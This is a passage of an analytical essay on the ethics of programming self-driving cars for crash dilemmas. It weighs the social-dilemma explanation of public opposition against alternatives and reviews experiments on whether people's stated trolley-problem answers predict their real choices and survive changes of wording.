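It even explains part of the drop from 59 to 21 in Study 6. A law about self-driving cars applies only to people who buy one, so someone can still defect by keeping his old car. But that would usually be more dangerous. Let c be the yearly risk of dying in an ordinary car, and e the yearly risk of dying because a utilitarian car sacrifices its passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could prevent up to 90 per cent of accidents. If deaths fell by as much, the owner of a utilitarian car would face a risk of 0.1c + e. He would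 be safer in his old car only if e were greater than 0.9c, meaning that passengers were sacrificed nearly as often as they now die in all ordinary crashes.

A buyer who thought only of his own safety should therefore accept the regulated car. People may refuse it because the idea of a car deciding to kill them is frightening, even if it rarely happens. When Gill asked respondents to divide 100 points among ten obstacles to self-driving cars by importance, the choice between protecting the passenger and protecting a pedestrian got the most, averaging 13.8 points, ahead of bad weather at 12.1.

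The same arithmetic supports a warning by Bonnefon and colleagues that a law could lead to more deaths by delaying the cars. The utilitarian rule lowers each person's risk by 9e a year, while a one-year delay adds about 0.9c to it. If e were a thousandth of c, that delay would cancel a hundred years of benefit from the rule.

### Why would people oppose the law?

A social dilemma gives people a reason to want a law. A person does best if he defects while others cooperate, but if he cannot have that, he should prefer that all cars be utilitarian. A law that everyone obeyed would reduce his risk from 10e to e. Yet average support for such a law was below the midpoint in both surveys that included the question.

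Some people may expect to gain less than others because they seldom walk. Suppose someone rides as much as everyone else, but his exposure on foot is w times the average. His risk is 10we if all cars are protective and still e if all are utilitarian, so he loses from the common rule if he walks less than a tenth as much as the average person. For half the population to lose, the other half would have to do more than 95 per cent of all the walking, which seems extreme even for American suburbs. But if the car could save only two pedestrians, anyone who walked less than half the average would lose, and there may be many such people. If this explanation is correct, opposition should be strongest among those who walk least, which a survey could easily check.

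Another possibility is that people may suspect others will cheat. If a share q of the other cars obey the law, an average walker who obeys it still gains when 10q is greater than 1, that is, when more than a tenth of the others comply. So this suspicion would have to be very strong. Besides, 67 per cent of respondents in Study 1 expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise deaths.

Distrusting the car's judgement would be more reasonable. Suppose a utilitarian car sometimes mistakes shadows for a crowd and needlessly kills its passenger, and the yearly probability of this is f. The average person then gains from the law only if e + f is less than 10e, or f is less than 9e. Since forced choices are rare, false alarms could well be more than nine times as common. The scenarios ruled out such mistakes, but respondents could have doubted this. Dong and colleagues also found that people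 would rather leave these decisions to a human driver than to AI. In Study 5, however, people were more willing to enforce the sacrifice when a program made it than when a human driver did, which is hard to explain if they mainly feared the program.

People may also want to protect their families. Suppose every car carries a parent and a child, so there are half as many cars per person and the choice is between two passengers and ten pedestrians. The risk to each person is e if all cars are utilitarian and 5e if all are protective. A parent who cares about the child's life as much as their own should still want the law, as long as the child also walks. Parents who love their families have more reason to defect, but they also benefit more from a rule that stops everyone else from defecting.

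The father who takes his daughter to school may instead find it worse to put her in a car with instructions to kill her than to expose her to a larger risk from other people's cars. He would then have a reason to oppose the law even if it made her safer. This would explain why support in Study 6 was highest when people imagined riding alone. But support was below half even then, so concern for family cannot be the whole explanation.

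### Volunteering to die

It seems more likely that people admire self-sacrifice but do not think the law may demand it. Similarly, Sheskin and Baumard found that many more people called turning the trolley acceptable than required in the switch case. Thomson held that nobody has to turn the trolley on himself. In Study 5, people thought the sacrifice equally moral whether a human driver or a program made it, but they were especially reluctant to force it on the driver.

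An experiment by Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, supports this explanation, although its best-known figure seems to contradict it. They asked 500 South Korean students to imagine a self-driving car approaching a fork at 100 kilometres an hour. One road led off a cliff and a group of pedestrians blocked the other. The car announced that it would drive off the cliff. The students could leave it alone, take control and hit the pedestrians, or take control and drive off the cliff themselves. In this case 88.2 per cent took control, compared with only 59.4 per cent when the car announced that it would hit the pedestrians.

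When the car planned to drive off the cliff, 441 students (88.2 per cent) took control, but the published percentages imply that 202 of them then drove off the cliff anyway. Another 59 left the car alone, so 261 students, or 52 per cent, chose to die. When the car was going to hit the pedestrians, about 38 per cent took control to die instead. The 88.2 per cent therefore measures how many wanted to make the decision, and only about half of all the students wanted to save themselves.

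Ju and Kim also asked what setting the students would want if they bought such a car and relied on it in emergencies. Of the 500, 349 wanted it always to put the driver first. Since only 239 had chosen to save themselves in the cliff scenario, at least 110 students said they would die for the pedestrians but wanted a car that would put them first. About nine in ten wanted the driver to have control in an emergency.

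Those 110 students resemble someone who would give a kidney to a stranger but would vote against a law requiring people to give one. They are not free-riders, and they need not be hypocrites. However, their answers were hypothetical, the sample included only students, and the questions came in a fixed order. The comparison also explains their answers about the law better than their answers about buying a utilitarian car, because someone who buys one has volunteered in advance. Perhaps these students wanted to be able to decide at the last moment, but a car that reacts faster than its driver could not always allow that.

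### Is the approval sincere?

People might also oppose the law because they never approved of the utilitarian car and only told the researchers what sounded decent. Mayer and colleagues tested this with 1,380 Germans, who imagined being a pedestrian the car could save by killing its five passengers. When asked directly, 41.0 per cent of one group said they wanted the car to save them.

The other participants also read a harmless statement, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with exactly one statement, or with both or neither, so nobody could tell what an individual thought about the car. But about 15.8 per cent of Germans have birthdays in those two months. If π is the share who want the car to save them, the share who answer "both or neither" should be 0.158π + 0.842(1 − π). Solving for π gave 40.1 per cent, almost the same as before. The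 method can detect flattering answers. In an earlier study early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94.5 per cent of people claimed to wash their hands properly when asked directly, but the indirect method gave 78.1 per cent.

This is good evidence that people were not just trying to impress the researchers. But it concerns what they thought the car should do from a pedestrian's point of view, so a test of buyers might turn out differently.

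Even a sincere answer may not express concern for everyone's welfare. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015), 283 Americans judged eight cases, such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. People endorsed the sacrifice more often in the half of the cases where it would also save them. Those who endorsed more sacrifices offered slightly less of an imaginary 100-dollar bonus to charity (a correlation of −0.12) and scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits (0.22). After the researchers controlled for those traits, endorsement had no clear relation to the donation.

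So a person may approve of sacrificing one to save ten without thinking that his own life counts no more than anyone else's. If he then buys a car that protects its passengers, he isn't betraying a principle he held. But this explains only some of the answers. The correlations are small, and killing someone with one's own hands is very different from choosing a car's program. More importantly, many of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of a sacrifice in which they would die, and a selfish person has no reason to do that.

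In *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2023) had 339 South Korean students rate sacrifices in three stories as an onlooker, as someone on the losing side and as someone the sacrifice would save. Among the 227 students of medicine and dentistry, the onlooker's ratings correlated at 0.75 with those from the saved side, but only 0.50 with those from the losing side. An onlooker's approval may therefore be closer to the view of the people who benefit. This is a reason for caution about the Moral Machine, whose visitors all answered as onlookers.

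### Choosing without knowing your place

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on the six surveys, offer a simpler explanation of the gap. People who imagine themselves only as passengers may forget that car buyers are pedestrians too. *How perspective-taking accessibility eliminates the moral hypocrisy*, a later conference paper, attributes the gap to scenarios that show only one side of the crash. The gap disappeared when respondents could consider both sides.

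This result fits poorly with the idea of a social dilemma. Someone reminded that he is also a pedestrian has a reason to want other people's cars to be utilitarian, but no selfish reason to buy one, because his own car will not run him over. If the reminder makes him willing to buy one, he is either treating the purchase as a vote on the rule for all cars or acting on principle, and a free-rider would do neither.

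In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman ran experiments based on the contractualists' veil of ignorance. In the car version, the respondent had an equal chance of being any of ten people. If the law required the car to swerve, the respondent would have one chance in ten of dying, and if it required the car to stay on course, nine in ten. According to Mayer and colleagues, people who had done this exercise gave more utilitarian answers to a later dilemma than people who had not.

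*Moral Decision Making* objects that the participants had to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective" and may simply have picked the better odds. This is a fair description of the exercise itself, since the veil gives everyone the same exposure and removes the chance to defect, so self-interest favors the better odds. But when participants gave the later answers, they no longer had any odds to improve, so they seem to have carried over some idea of fairness.

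Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022) tried to remove self-interest altogether by giving respondents an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Each person's chance of dying is then one half whichever way the car goes, so his only reason to prefer the utilitarian car is that it saves more people. Respondents did value it more than the protective car. In practice, however, people do not face these risks equally. Someone who rarely walks could accept the result of either exercise and still vote against the law when he considered his own situation.

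### What would separate a dilemma from a pretence

The six surveys did not ask the most useful question, which is whether people would prefer a world where every car, including their own, is utilitarian or one where every car is protective. People in a social dilemma would choose the utilitarian world, even though they would each like an exception for themselves, while people who only pretended to approve of utilitarian cars would choose the protective world if their answers were anonymous. Researchers would also need to ask about approval both directly and by the indirect method, because someone can sincerely think the utilitarian car is right and still care more about their own safety.

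| What lies behind the answers | Approval when nobody can trace the answer | Choice between the two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| A social dilemma | Stays the same | All cars utilitarian |
| Insincere approval | Falls | All cars protective |
| Sincere approval, but self-interest is stronger | Stays the same | All cars protective |
| An objection to compulsion | Stays the same | All cars utilitarian if makers agree to it freely, but not if the law requires it |

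The survey should also vary the number of pedestrians and the respondent's time on foot. In a social dilemma, support for the common rule should rise with both and be weak among people for whom 10w is less than 1. If support is equally low among people who walk everywhere, the dilemma does not explain the low support.

*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes a game that researchers could adapt to test this. Four people each program a car either to swerve into a wall or to drive on into five pedestrians, without knowing what the others have chosen. The chance of serious injury varies from 10 to 90 per cent. If the players could also vote on a program for all four cars, those who drove on when choosing alone but voted for everyone to swerve would be in a social dilemma. The vote would be more convincing if losing it had real consequences for the players, as in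 experiments with real shocks, because it is easy to be generous when the only risk is an imaginary injury.

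## Do stated answers predict what people do?

Nearly all the evidence about sacrificial dilemmas comes from people who were only imagining them. A few researchers have had people make decisions about real money, live mice or human volunteers. Their results bear on whether as many people act in a certain way as say they would, and on whether they are the same people. If 60 people in a hundred say they would press a button and 60 press it, a survey has predicted the total correctly, even if half of those who pressed had said no. A designer who wants the public's average view needs only the total to be right. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system starts from a model of each person, so the answers must also predict what each person does, or at least be wrong in ways that cancel out.

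### Acceptable, or what you would do

Even before anyone acts, what people say they would do can differ from what they judge acceptable. Tassy and colleagues found that students were more willing to say they would sacrifice a person than to call it acceptable, except when the victim was a close relative. Nine of the 24 dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to repair an old television or buy a new one for the same price. Judgements and choices agreed almost exactly on these, so the difference in wording does not produce a gap by itself.

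In the moral dilemmas, the gap depended on who would die. Each row below comes from a different group of 30 students and gives the probability of a utilitarian answer.

| Possible victim | "Is it acceptable?" | "Would you?" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child or sibling | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| More distant relative | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Close friend | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Stranger | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Judgement differs by 0.12 between the top and bottom rows, and choice differs by 0.28. The number of people saved also made a difference, although the article's abstract states that it did not. As that number rose from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands, the probability rose from 0.35 to 0.50 for judgement and from 0.47 to 0.63 for choice, so it affected both about equally.

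So personal attachments affect people's answers to "Would you?" more than their answers to "Is it acceptable?" A car has no such attachments, and when the people at risk are strangers, the two sets of answers differ only modestly. But both columns record students' written answers, not what they did in a real situation.

### Pain for money

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues compared what people say they would do with what they actually do when they can profit from harming someone. Unlike in a sacrificial dilemma, only the person deciding benefits from the harm. Each of 20 participants in Cambridge received a £20 note and met a second volunteer, who was supposedly about to get twenty electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could give up as much as £1 to weaken it, and giving up the full £1 cancelled it. Participants kept whatever money was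 left at the end, multiplied by a random number of up to ten. They watched the volunteer's hand react on a video link, but the volunteer was working for the researchers, who had filmed the shocks beforehand.

When the pain was real, people kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep an average of £1.53. The researchers asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74 per cent wrongly expected people to be kinder when the pain was real.

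The comparison is imperfect because the written version only asked people whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The published average and spread match what would result if two of the 26 people kept all the money and the other 24 kept none. Someone who would have paid half could not say so in the written version, while people in the real version had twenty chances to compromise.

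FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried more detailed versions in which both the money and the pain were still imaginary. The more detail people had, the more money they kept. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the volunteer, felt a sample shock and made all twenty decisions. They kept about as much as people with a real banknote. The groups are small, but real stakes may matter less than knowing what the situation is like and having the same options. If so, surveys that provide both could predict behaviour much better than a short paragraph and a yes-or-no question do.

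### A virtual footbridge

Virtual reality lets researchers see how people act without anyone being hurt. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) used it to stage Thomson's footbridge dilemma. The participant stands behind a large man as a trolley approaches five people on the track. A voice says that pushing the man would derail the trolley and that the choice is the participant's. The participant has ten seconds to push him with a joystick, and the man shouts if pushed.

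*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In every comparison with text that it lists for the classic dilemmas, more people sacrificed one person to save several in virtual reality. In one footbridge study, 70 per cent of 20 people wearing a headset pushed the man. Of another 20 who read the case as text, 20 per cent called pushing acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it. A second study found 63 per cent in virtual reality against 10 per cent with text. The gap is often much smaller. Another footbridge study found 43 per cent against 31, and one switch study found 82 against 77.

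Part of the large gap may come from the procedure. The people wearing headsets had just done a practice task that required pushing an object, and a voice then suggested pushing the man. They also knew that he was a virtual figure. A virtual reality study cannot show whether they acted more as they would on a real bridge or more as they would in a game.

### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) wanted a dilemma with a live victim present. They used mice because they thought human victims would have to consent, and the situation would then no longer be a trolley case.

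In an online questionnaire, 208 students at Ghent University in Belgium rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the sacrifice was in each of ten ordinary trolley-style dilemmas. They also answered questions about their empathy, psychopathic traits, enjoyment of thinking, and feelings about animals. One to two weeks later they came to the laboratory one at a time. An experimenter told them that they would have to make a real ethical decision, that the study was not about obedience, and that they could leave at any point without losing their course credit.

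The room had two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice in it and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer on a laptop reached zero, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse instead. The timer then started, but no mouse ever received a shock. Fifteen students never turned up and one withdrew on seeing the cages, which left 192 decisions.

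A second group of 83 students from the same pool answered the ten dilemmas, read a description of the cages and said whether they would press the button. In this group, 66 per cent said they would, while 84 per cent of the students who stood in front of the mice pressed it.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether answers to the ten dilemmas predicted who would press. Among the students who only imagined the mice, one extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of saying yes by 2.14, enough to raise a 66 per cent chance to about 81. Among those who faced the mice, it multiplied the odds of pressing by 1.35, enough to raise an 84 per cent chance to about 88. This second effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.406). None of the personality measures predicted the real decision either. Students with more psychopathic traits had approved of more sacrifices in the dilemmas, as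 in earlier research, but they were no more likely to press. Bostyn and colleagues take this as a sign that the students who pressed did so out of concern for the mice.

Students' answers to the ten dilemmas predicted how the decision felt, even if they did not show what the students would do. Those who had approved of more sacrifices pressed sooner, doubted less and were less uncomfortable.

Some students doubted that a shock would come, but excluding the sceptics did not change the results. Students said afterwards that they had been 55 per cent sure, on average, that there would be no shock. They had already been told that there was none, which probably raised the figure. Only 12 claimed to have been certain, and most reported a good deal of discomfort.

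### The dispute over the mice

Four groups of psychologists published commentaries in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) made the most damaging point about the statistics. The ten dilemmas had a significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in the other, but nobody had tested whether the two effects differed. Evans and Brandt tested this and found no significant difference (p = 0.32). They also calculated that the study had only a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference if one existed, a measure known as power. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, favoured "no difference" by about 3.5 to 1. They accepted that more people pressed in the real case.

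In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study was far too small for this comparison and warned against reading much into the failure to find a difference. They calculated another Bayes factor, which favoured their own view, but said neither factor was strong enough to decide the matter. They still stood by the result for the real mice because, with 192 students, the study had a 97 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the hypothetical group.

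The published figures hardly support that confidence. An estimate of 1.35 with that p-value has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both no effect and the other group's 2.14. The interval is probably so wide because only about thirty students left the button alone, which makes it hard to find out what distinguished them. The groups also answered the ten dilemmas at different times. Students who imagined the mice had just answered them and may have wanted to be consistent, whereas students who faced real mice had answered them a week or two before.

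Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the difference between each student's ratings of making the sacrifice and refusing it. This measure came close to predicting the real decision. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtracting one rating from the other discards information, and added that a small effect would hardly change their conclusion. Plunkett and Greene also said that trolley cases are mainly meant to explain why the same person judges the switch and the footbridge differently, not to sort people into types. That is a fair point for most psychologists, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to model each voter.

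The objection that matters most for machines comes from Colman, Gold and Pulford in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. Students judged what was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, but in the laboratory the researchers recorded what they did, and nobody asked the students in front of the cages whether pressing the button was right. A student who had disapproved of sacrifices on paper and then pressed may have acted against his judgement, or he may have judged the real case differently from the imaginary ones. The experiment does not show which, and the two explanations have very different implications for someone who wants to follow public judgement.

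Colman and colleagues also had contrary evidence from an experiment they published in 2014. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, instead of five, would lose a meal. Among people who imagined the choice, 91 per cent of the British and 73 per cent of the Chinese participants said they would click. When the meals were real, only 80 and 49 per cent did. Bostyn and Roets replied that withholding a meal is unlike inflicting pain, that the children were on another continent, and that the experiment left the children with extra food whatever anyone clicked. All this is true, but it only explains why the results might differ, not why they point in opposite directions.

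In a later version, Colman and colleagues also asked people for their judgements. More people thought it permissible to click the switch than to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, but about as many people dragged the photograph as clicked the switch. People's judgements of what was right were still related to what they did. Colman and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because people consider more than whether an act is permissible when they decide what to do.

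### Two decisions about the same people

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) later used human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants faced three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. The three were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. In one version, which Bostyn describes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants who wanted to redirect the shock had to go over to the third person, make eye contact and push a button at that person's shoulder.

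Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about a general who must decide whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. This time the answers did predict behaviour. The published article calls the link moderate, and Bostyn's essay calls it "only very modest". Neither having to act close up nor the sex of the possible victims made a significant difference. This experiment had human victims and four times as many participants as the mouse experiment, so it is the better evidence on whether stated answers predict individual decisions, and they seem to do so weakly.

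The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third reversed their decision, mostly to share out the pain. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version with 438 participants, 35 per cent reversed their decision.

Whether it is surprising that a third of participants changed their decision depends on how many chose each option the first time. Suppose each participant redirects the shock with probability p, and the second decision is independent of the first. A participant then redirects first and refrains second with probability p(1 − p), and does the reverse with the same probability, so the two decisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

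| Share who redirect each time (p) | Share who would switch if the decisions were unrelated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 79% | 33% |
| 83% | 28% |

Whether a switching rate of a third shows consistency depends on how many participants redirected the shock each time. If half did, half would switch by chance, so a third switching would mean that they were fairly consistent. If five in six did, a third could switch only if everyone who refrained the first time redirected the shock the second time. Bostyn writes that the first decision "told us nothing" about the second. If the decisions were independent in this way, a third would switch only if about 79 per cent or about 21 per cent redirected the shock each time.

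Even if participants' first decisions don't predict their second, they may not have been choosing at random. Suppose 79 of 100 people redirect the harm from a pair to one person the first time. The second time, 62 of them redirect it again, and 17 stop to spare the person who has just suffered. Of the 21 who first did nothing, 17 now redirect the harm because the pair suffered last time, and four still refuse. Everyone has a reason for their choice, but about four in five of each group redirect the second time, so the first decision doesn't help predict the second.

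Participants' reasons were often neither utilitarian nor deontological. Some thought that pain is easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone should be spared. Others did not want to be responsible and left the outcome to fate. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the leading theory of moral judgement, objects to classing every choice to act as utilitarian and every choice to do nothing as deontological, and these answers support that objection. A participant who spared the person sitting alone had compared the suffering on each side and concluded that two shared shocks were better than one suffered alone.

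### Answers from years before

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether answers predict choices over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley cases online four to five years earlier. The new task replaced the people on the tracks with bags of money, each standing for another participant's one-dollar bonus. Participants decided whether to pull the lever in 15 scenarios, with zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track. Dickinson then drew one scenario and one decision-maker at random, and the bonuses the trolley hit were lost. The decision-maker's own dollar was safe, so they had no selfish reason to choose either track.

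People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the old cases were 13 percentage points more likely to do so in all the new ones. People who had once let the larger number die were about 18 points more likely to let the larger number of bonuses be lost, though only about one participant in twenty did this. Old answers predicted less well who would pull the lever when it did no good.

Many of these scenarios are hardly dilemmas. If there are five bonuses on one track and none on the other, people only need to pay attention to see what to do. When Dickinson counted only the scenarios with unequal amounts on both tracks, where saving the larger number costs somebody a dollar, the 13 points shrank to seven, which is not significant by the usual two-sided test. So part of what lasted over the years may be carefulness. People who did well on a test of questions with tempting wrong answers also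 made fewer pointless sacrifices, but Dickinson had already adjusted for those scores to get the 13 points, so that kind of carefulness does not explain everything. It is still striking that a few clicks predicted anything so much later. Dickinson also cites a 2025 replication of the mouse study and describes the results with mice as mixed.

### No single direction

The experiments do not show that people always overstate their willingness to sacrifice someone by the same amount, so a designer cannot correct a survey result by subtracting a fixed amount.

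| Experiment | What people said | What people did | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% would redirect the shock | 84% did | More utilitarian |
| Virtual footbridge (Francis and colleagues) | 10% would push | 70% did | More utilitarian |
| Orphanage meals (Colman and colleagues) | 91% (British) and 73% (Chinese) would click | 80% and 49% did | Less utilitarian |
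| Shocks for money (FeldmanHall and colleagues) | Would keep £1.53 of £20 | Kept £12.52 | More selfish |

One explanation is the hot-cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how strongly they will feel when they have to act. In the laboratory, that feeling might be pity for five mice in a cage or desire for a banknote, which push behaviour in different directions. This would account for three of the rows. It is less convincing for the meals, where clicking a switch that affected distant children should have stirred few feelings, and it could probably also have explained the opposite results in the other rows. Researchers can't use experiments on mice to correct a survey about cars until a theory predicts in advance which way behaviour will differ from stated answers.

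### Judgement or behaviour?

Stated answers and actual behavior sometimes give a designer the same rule. In the mouse experiment, most people said they would press the button, and most did. In the footbridge case, most people refused to push in the written version but pushed in virtual reality, so a program that followed the majority would act differently depending on which version it had learned from.

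One reason to rely on behaviour rather than stated answers is that ticking a box has no consequences. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people answering hypothetical questions may be more concerned to look virtuous than people who have to act. Someone who walks up to a stranger and presses a button on his shoulder has presumably taken the question seriously. Real situations also contain details that a written scenario leaves out, and few survey designers would have thought to ask whether pain is worse when suffered alone. Finally, if public opinion matters only because people must be willing to use a machine, as with their reluctance to buy a utilitarian car, then a regulator needs to know what they do.

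The argument for relying on people's stated judgements rather than their behaviour is that behaviour reflects more than values. The people in Cambridge kept most of their money while a stranger was in pain, but nobody would conclude that a machine should hurt strangers for its owner's profit. People also make mistakes. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a driving simulator in which 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. More than a third failed to choose the empty side even when there were five pedestrians on the other, and a program that learned from them would copy this error.

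Many of the things that make people act differently from how they judge are absent in a machine. It does not panic or want the banknote, and its makers can take their time deciding what it should do. Nor does the car share the father's doubt that he could press the button. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in another commentary on the mice, pointed out that few people ever face such a dilemma but everyone judges those who do. Similarly, after a crash, millions of people who were not controlling the car will judge what it did.

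People who answer a hypothetical question in comfort can still be poorly informed. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, suggest that strange scenarios may not trigger people's normal moral thinking. In their experiment, quiz contestants stood to lose their winnings, and people judged the real case differently from the imaginary one. Designers therefore cannot simply disregard behaviour and rely on survey answers.

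What people think of their decision after they have made it is a better guide. Someone who kept the £12 and is ashamed of it has not changed his view of what is right, so his behaviour should carry no weight. A student who said he would never shock a mouse, then did, and now thinks he was right has learned something about the case that he missed on paper. His behaviour should count, but only because it changed his judgement. If the father froze at the button and regretted it, his original answer would stand. In all three cases, we should rely on the person's judgement once he knows what the decision is like. The mouse experimenters came close to measuring this when they asked about doubt and discomfort. They also needed to ask whether the student now thought that pressing the button was right and, ideally, whether a machine in his place should have pressed it.

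Researchers can get closer to such judgements without giving anyone electric shocks. In the most detailed hypothetical version of FeldmanHall and colleagues' study, the money and pain were imaginary, yet people's answers were much like others' actual behaviour. A survey about cars could likewise take people through a series of crashes and show them the consequences before asking what the rule should be.

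A survey should also let respondents take into account what has already happened. The participants who reversed themselves did so because the same person would otherwise have suffered twice, and a question about a single crash doesn't let people say that this matters. A kidney exchange could act on this preference because its records show which patients have already lost out to others, but a car has no such record for two strangers it meets on the road.

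## Do the answers survive a change of wording or date?

Surveys about single crashes also leave out the answer that a car should not choose between people by their traits. When Bigman and Gray added that answer, most people chose it. Some answers changed too when other researchers varied how much background people got, or asked the same people the same question a few days later.

### A third option

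Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations, eight questions about how self-driving cars should be programmed. Each question dealt with one feature, such as age. About half the respondents had to choose between two groups, for example between killing children to save elderly people and killing elderly people to save children. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

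People were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups were probably alike. If they were, at least 85.6 per cent of people (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would have picked the women when forced to choose and ignored sex when allowed to. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, since someone can think a car should ignore sex and still pick the women if told that it can't. But a designer who sees only the forced answers will wrongly conclude that people want cars to favour women. Forcing the choice also makes weak preferences look strong. Visitors to the Moral Machine, who could decide on other grounds, favoured women only slightly.

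In a second study, 843 Americans could choose a car that ignores a given personal feature when deciding whom to save and whom to kill. Large majorities wanted it to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent wanted it to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as how many people are in danger, to one that also considers who they are.

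Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the first two options used the word "kill" and the third did not. They argue that the third could just as well have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the second study, where the third option did mention killing, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions.

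They also argue that the two methods measure different things. A question about policy covers one feature at a time, so it can't show how much age matters when it conflicts with the number of lives. The Moral Machine can. Its visitors couldn't say outright that age should not count, but they could ignore age and decide by something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero, but it was one of the largest.

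Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after their thirteen decisions. There was one slider for each of the nine features, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for lawful pedestrians stayed strong. The most common position was equality for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, where the original preferences had been weak. The sliders and scenarios clearly differed only on status, where visitors had favoured people of high status in the scenarios but mostly chose equality on the slider. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's earlier preference, which may have kept some people close to it.

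Data from both sides support saving the greater number and ignoring sex, fitness and status. The main disagreement is about age, and support for ignoring it depends heavily on how the question is worded.

| What the neutral option said about a child and an elderly person | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77% |
| Decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering age (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61% |
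| Follow a stated rule, such as choosing at random (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% |

The last row comes from *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025). They point out that "equally" does not specify what a car should do. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it can ignore their sex by staying on course, by choosing at random or by alternating from one crash to the next. They asked 102 people about age, sex and status, each time with one of these rules as the third option. Staying on course was the most popular (76 per cent), ahead of choosing at random (67) and alternating (61). Visitors to the Moral Machine hardly cared whether the car stayed on course, so people may value staying on course mainly as a way to avoid picking a victim. The three rows come from different samples, which may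 explain part of the drop. Still, the majority changes sides between the second row and the third, so a designer who followed one survey would build a different car from a designer who followed the other.

Questions about single cases miss such views for a more general reason. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that some of what people want from a rule concerns all its decisions taken together. Suppose a woman wants cars to kill men and women equally often. Her answer about one crash depends on what happened in the others, which the question doesn't mention. She may pick the man today and the woman tomorrow, and a researcher will record this as inconsistency. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest preferences of this kind cannot be detected from such answers, no matter how many a researcher collects.

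### With and without the story

Surveys also differ in how much they explain. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) gave 334 French psychology students three cases, including the footbridge, in which killing a stranger at close quarters would save five people. Half the students read the usual story, then answered how appropriate the act was and whether they would do it. The other half saw only these two questions, which named the act and the five people it would save.

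The story made no difference to how appropriate the students thought the sacrifice was, but it made them more willing to carry out the sacrifice, by about half a point on a six-point scale. The share who were less willing to act than their own judgement suggested was 68 per cent without the story and 50 per cent with it.

The story said that this was the only way to save the five and that it would work. Students who had read the story found these claims somewhat more plausible, but this difference accounts for only about a sixth of the effect on willingness (0.08 of 0.50 points). In an earlier experiment, *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022) also found that people were more willing to take an action when it was more plausible, while setting the dilemma in the pandemic changed nothing.

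In Tassy and colleagues' experiment, too, a family tie affected choices more than judgements. A designer who wants answers that don't depend on how much the survey explains should therefore ask what is acceptable. But this doesn't protect against every change of wording. Bigman and Gray asked what cars should be programmed to do, which is closer to a judgement than a personal choice, and the answers about age still changed with the wording.

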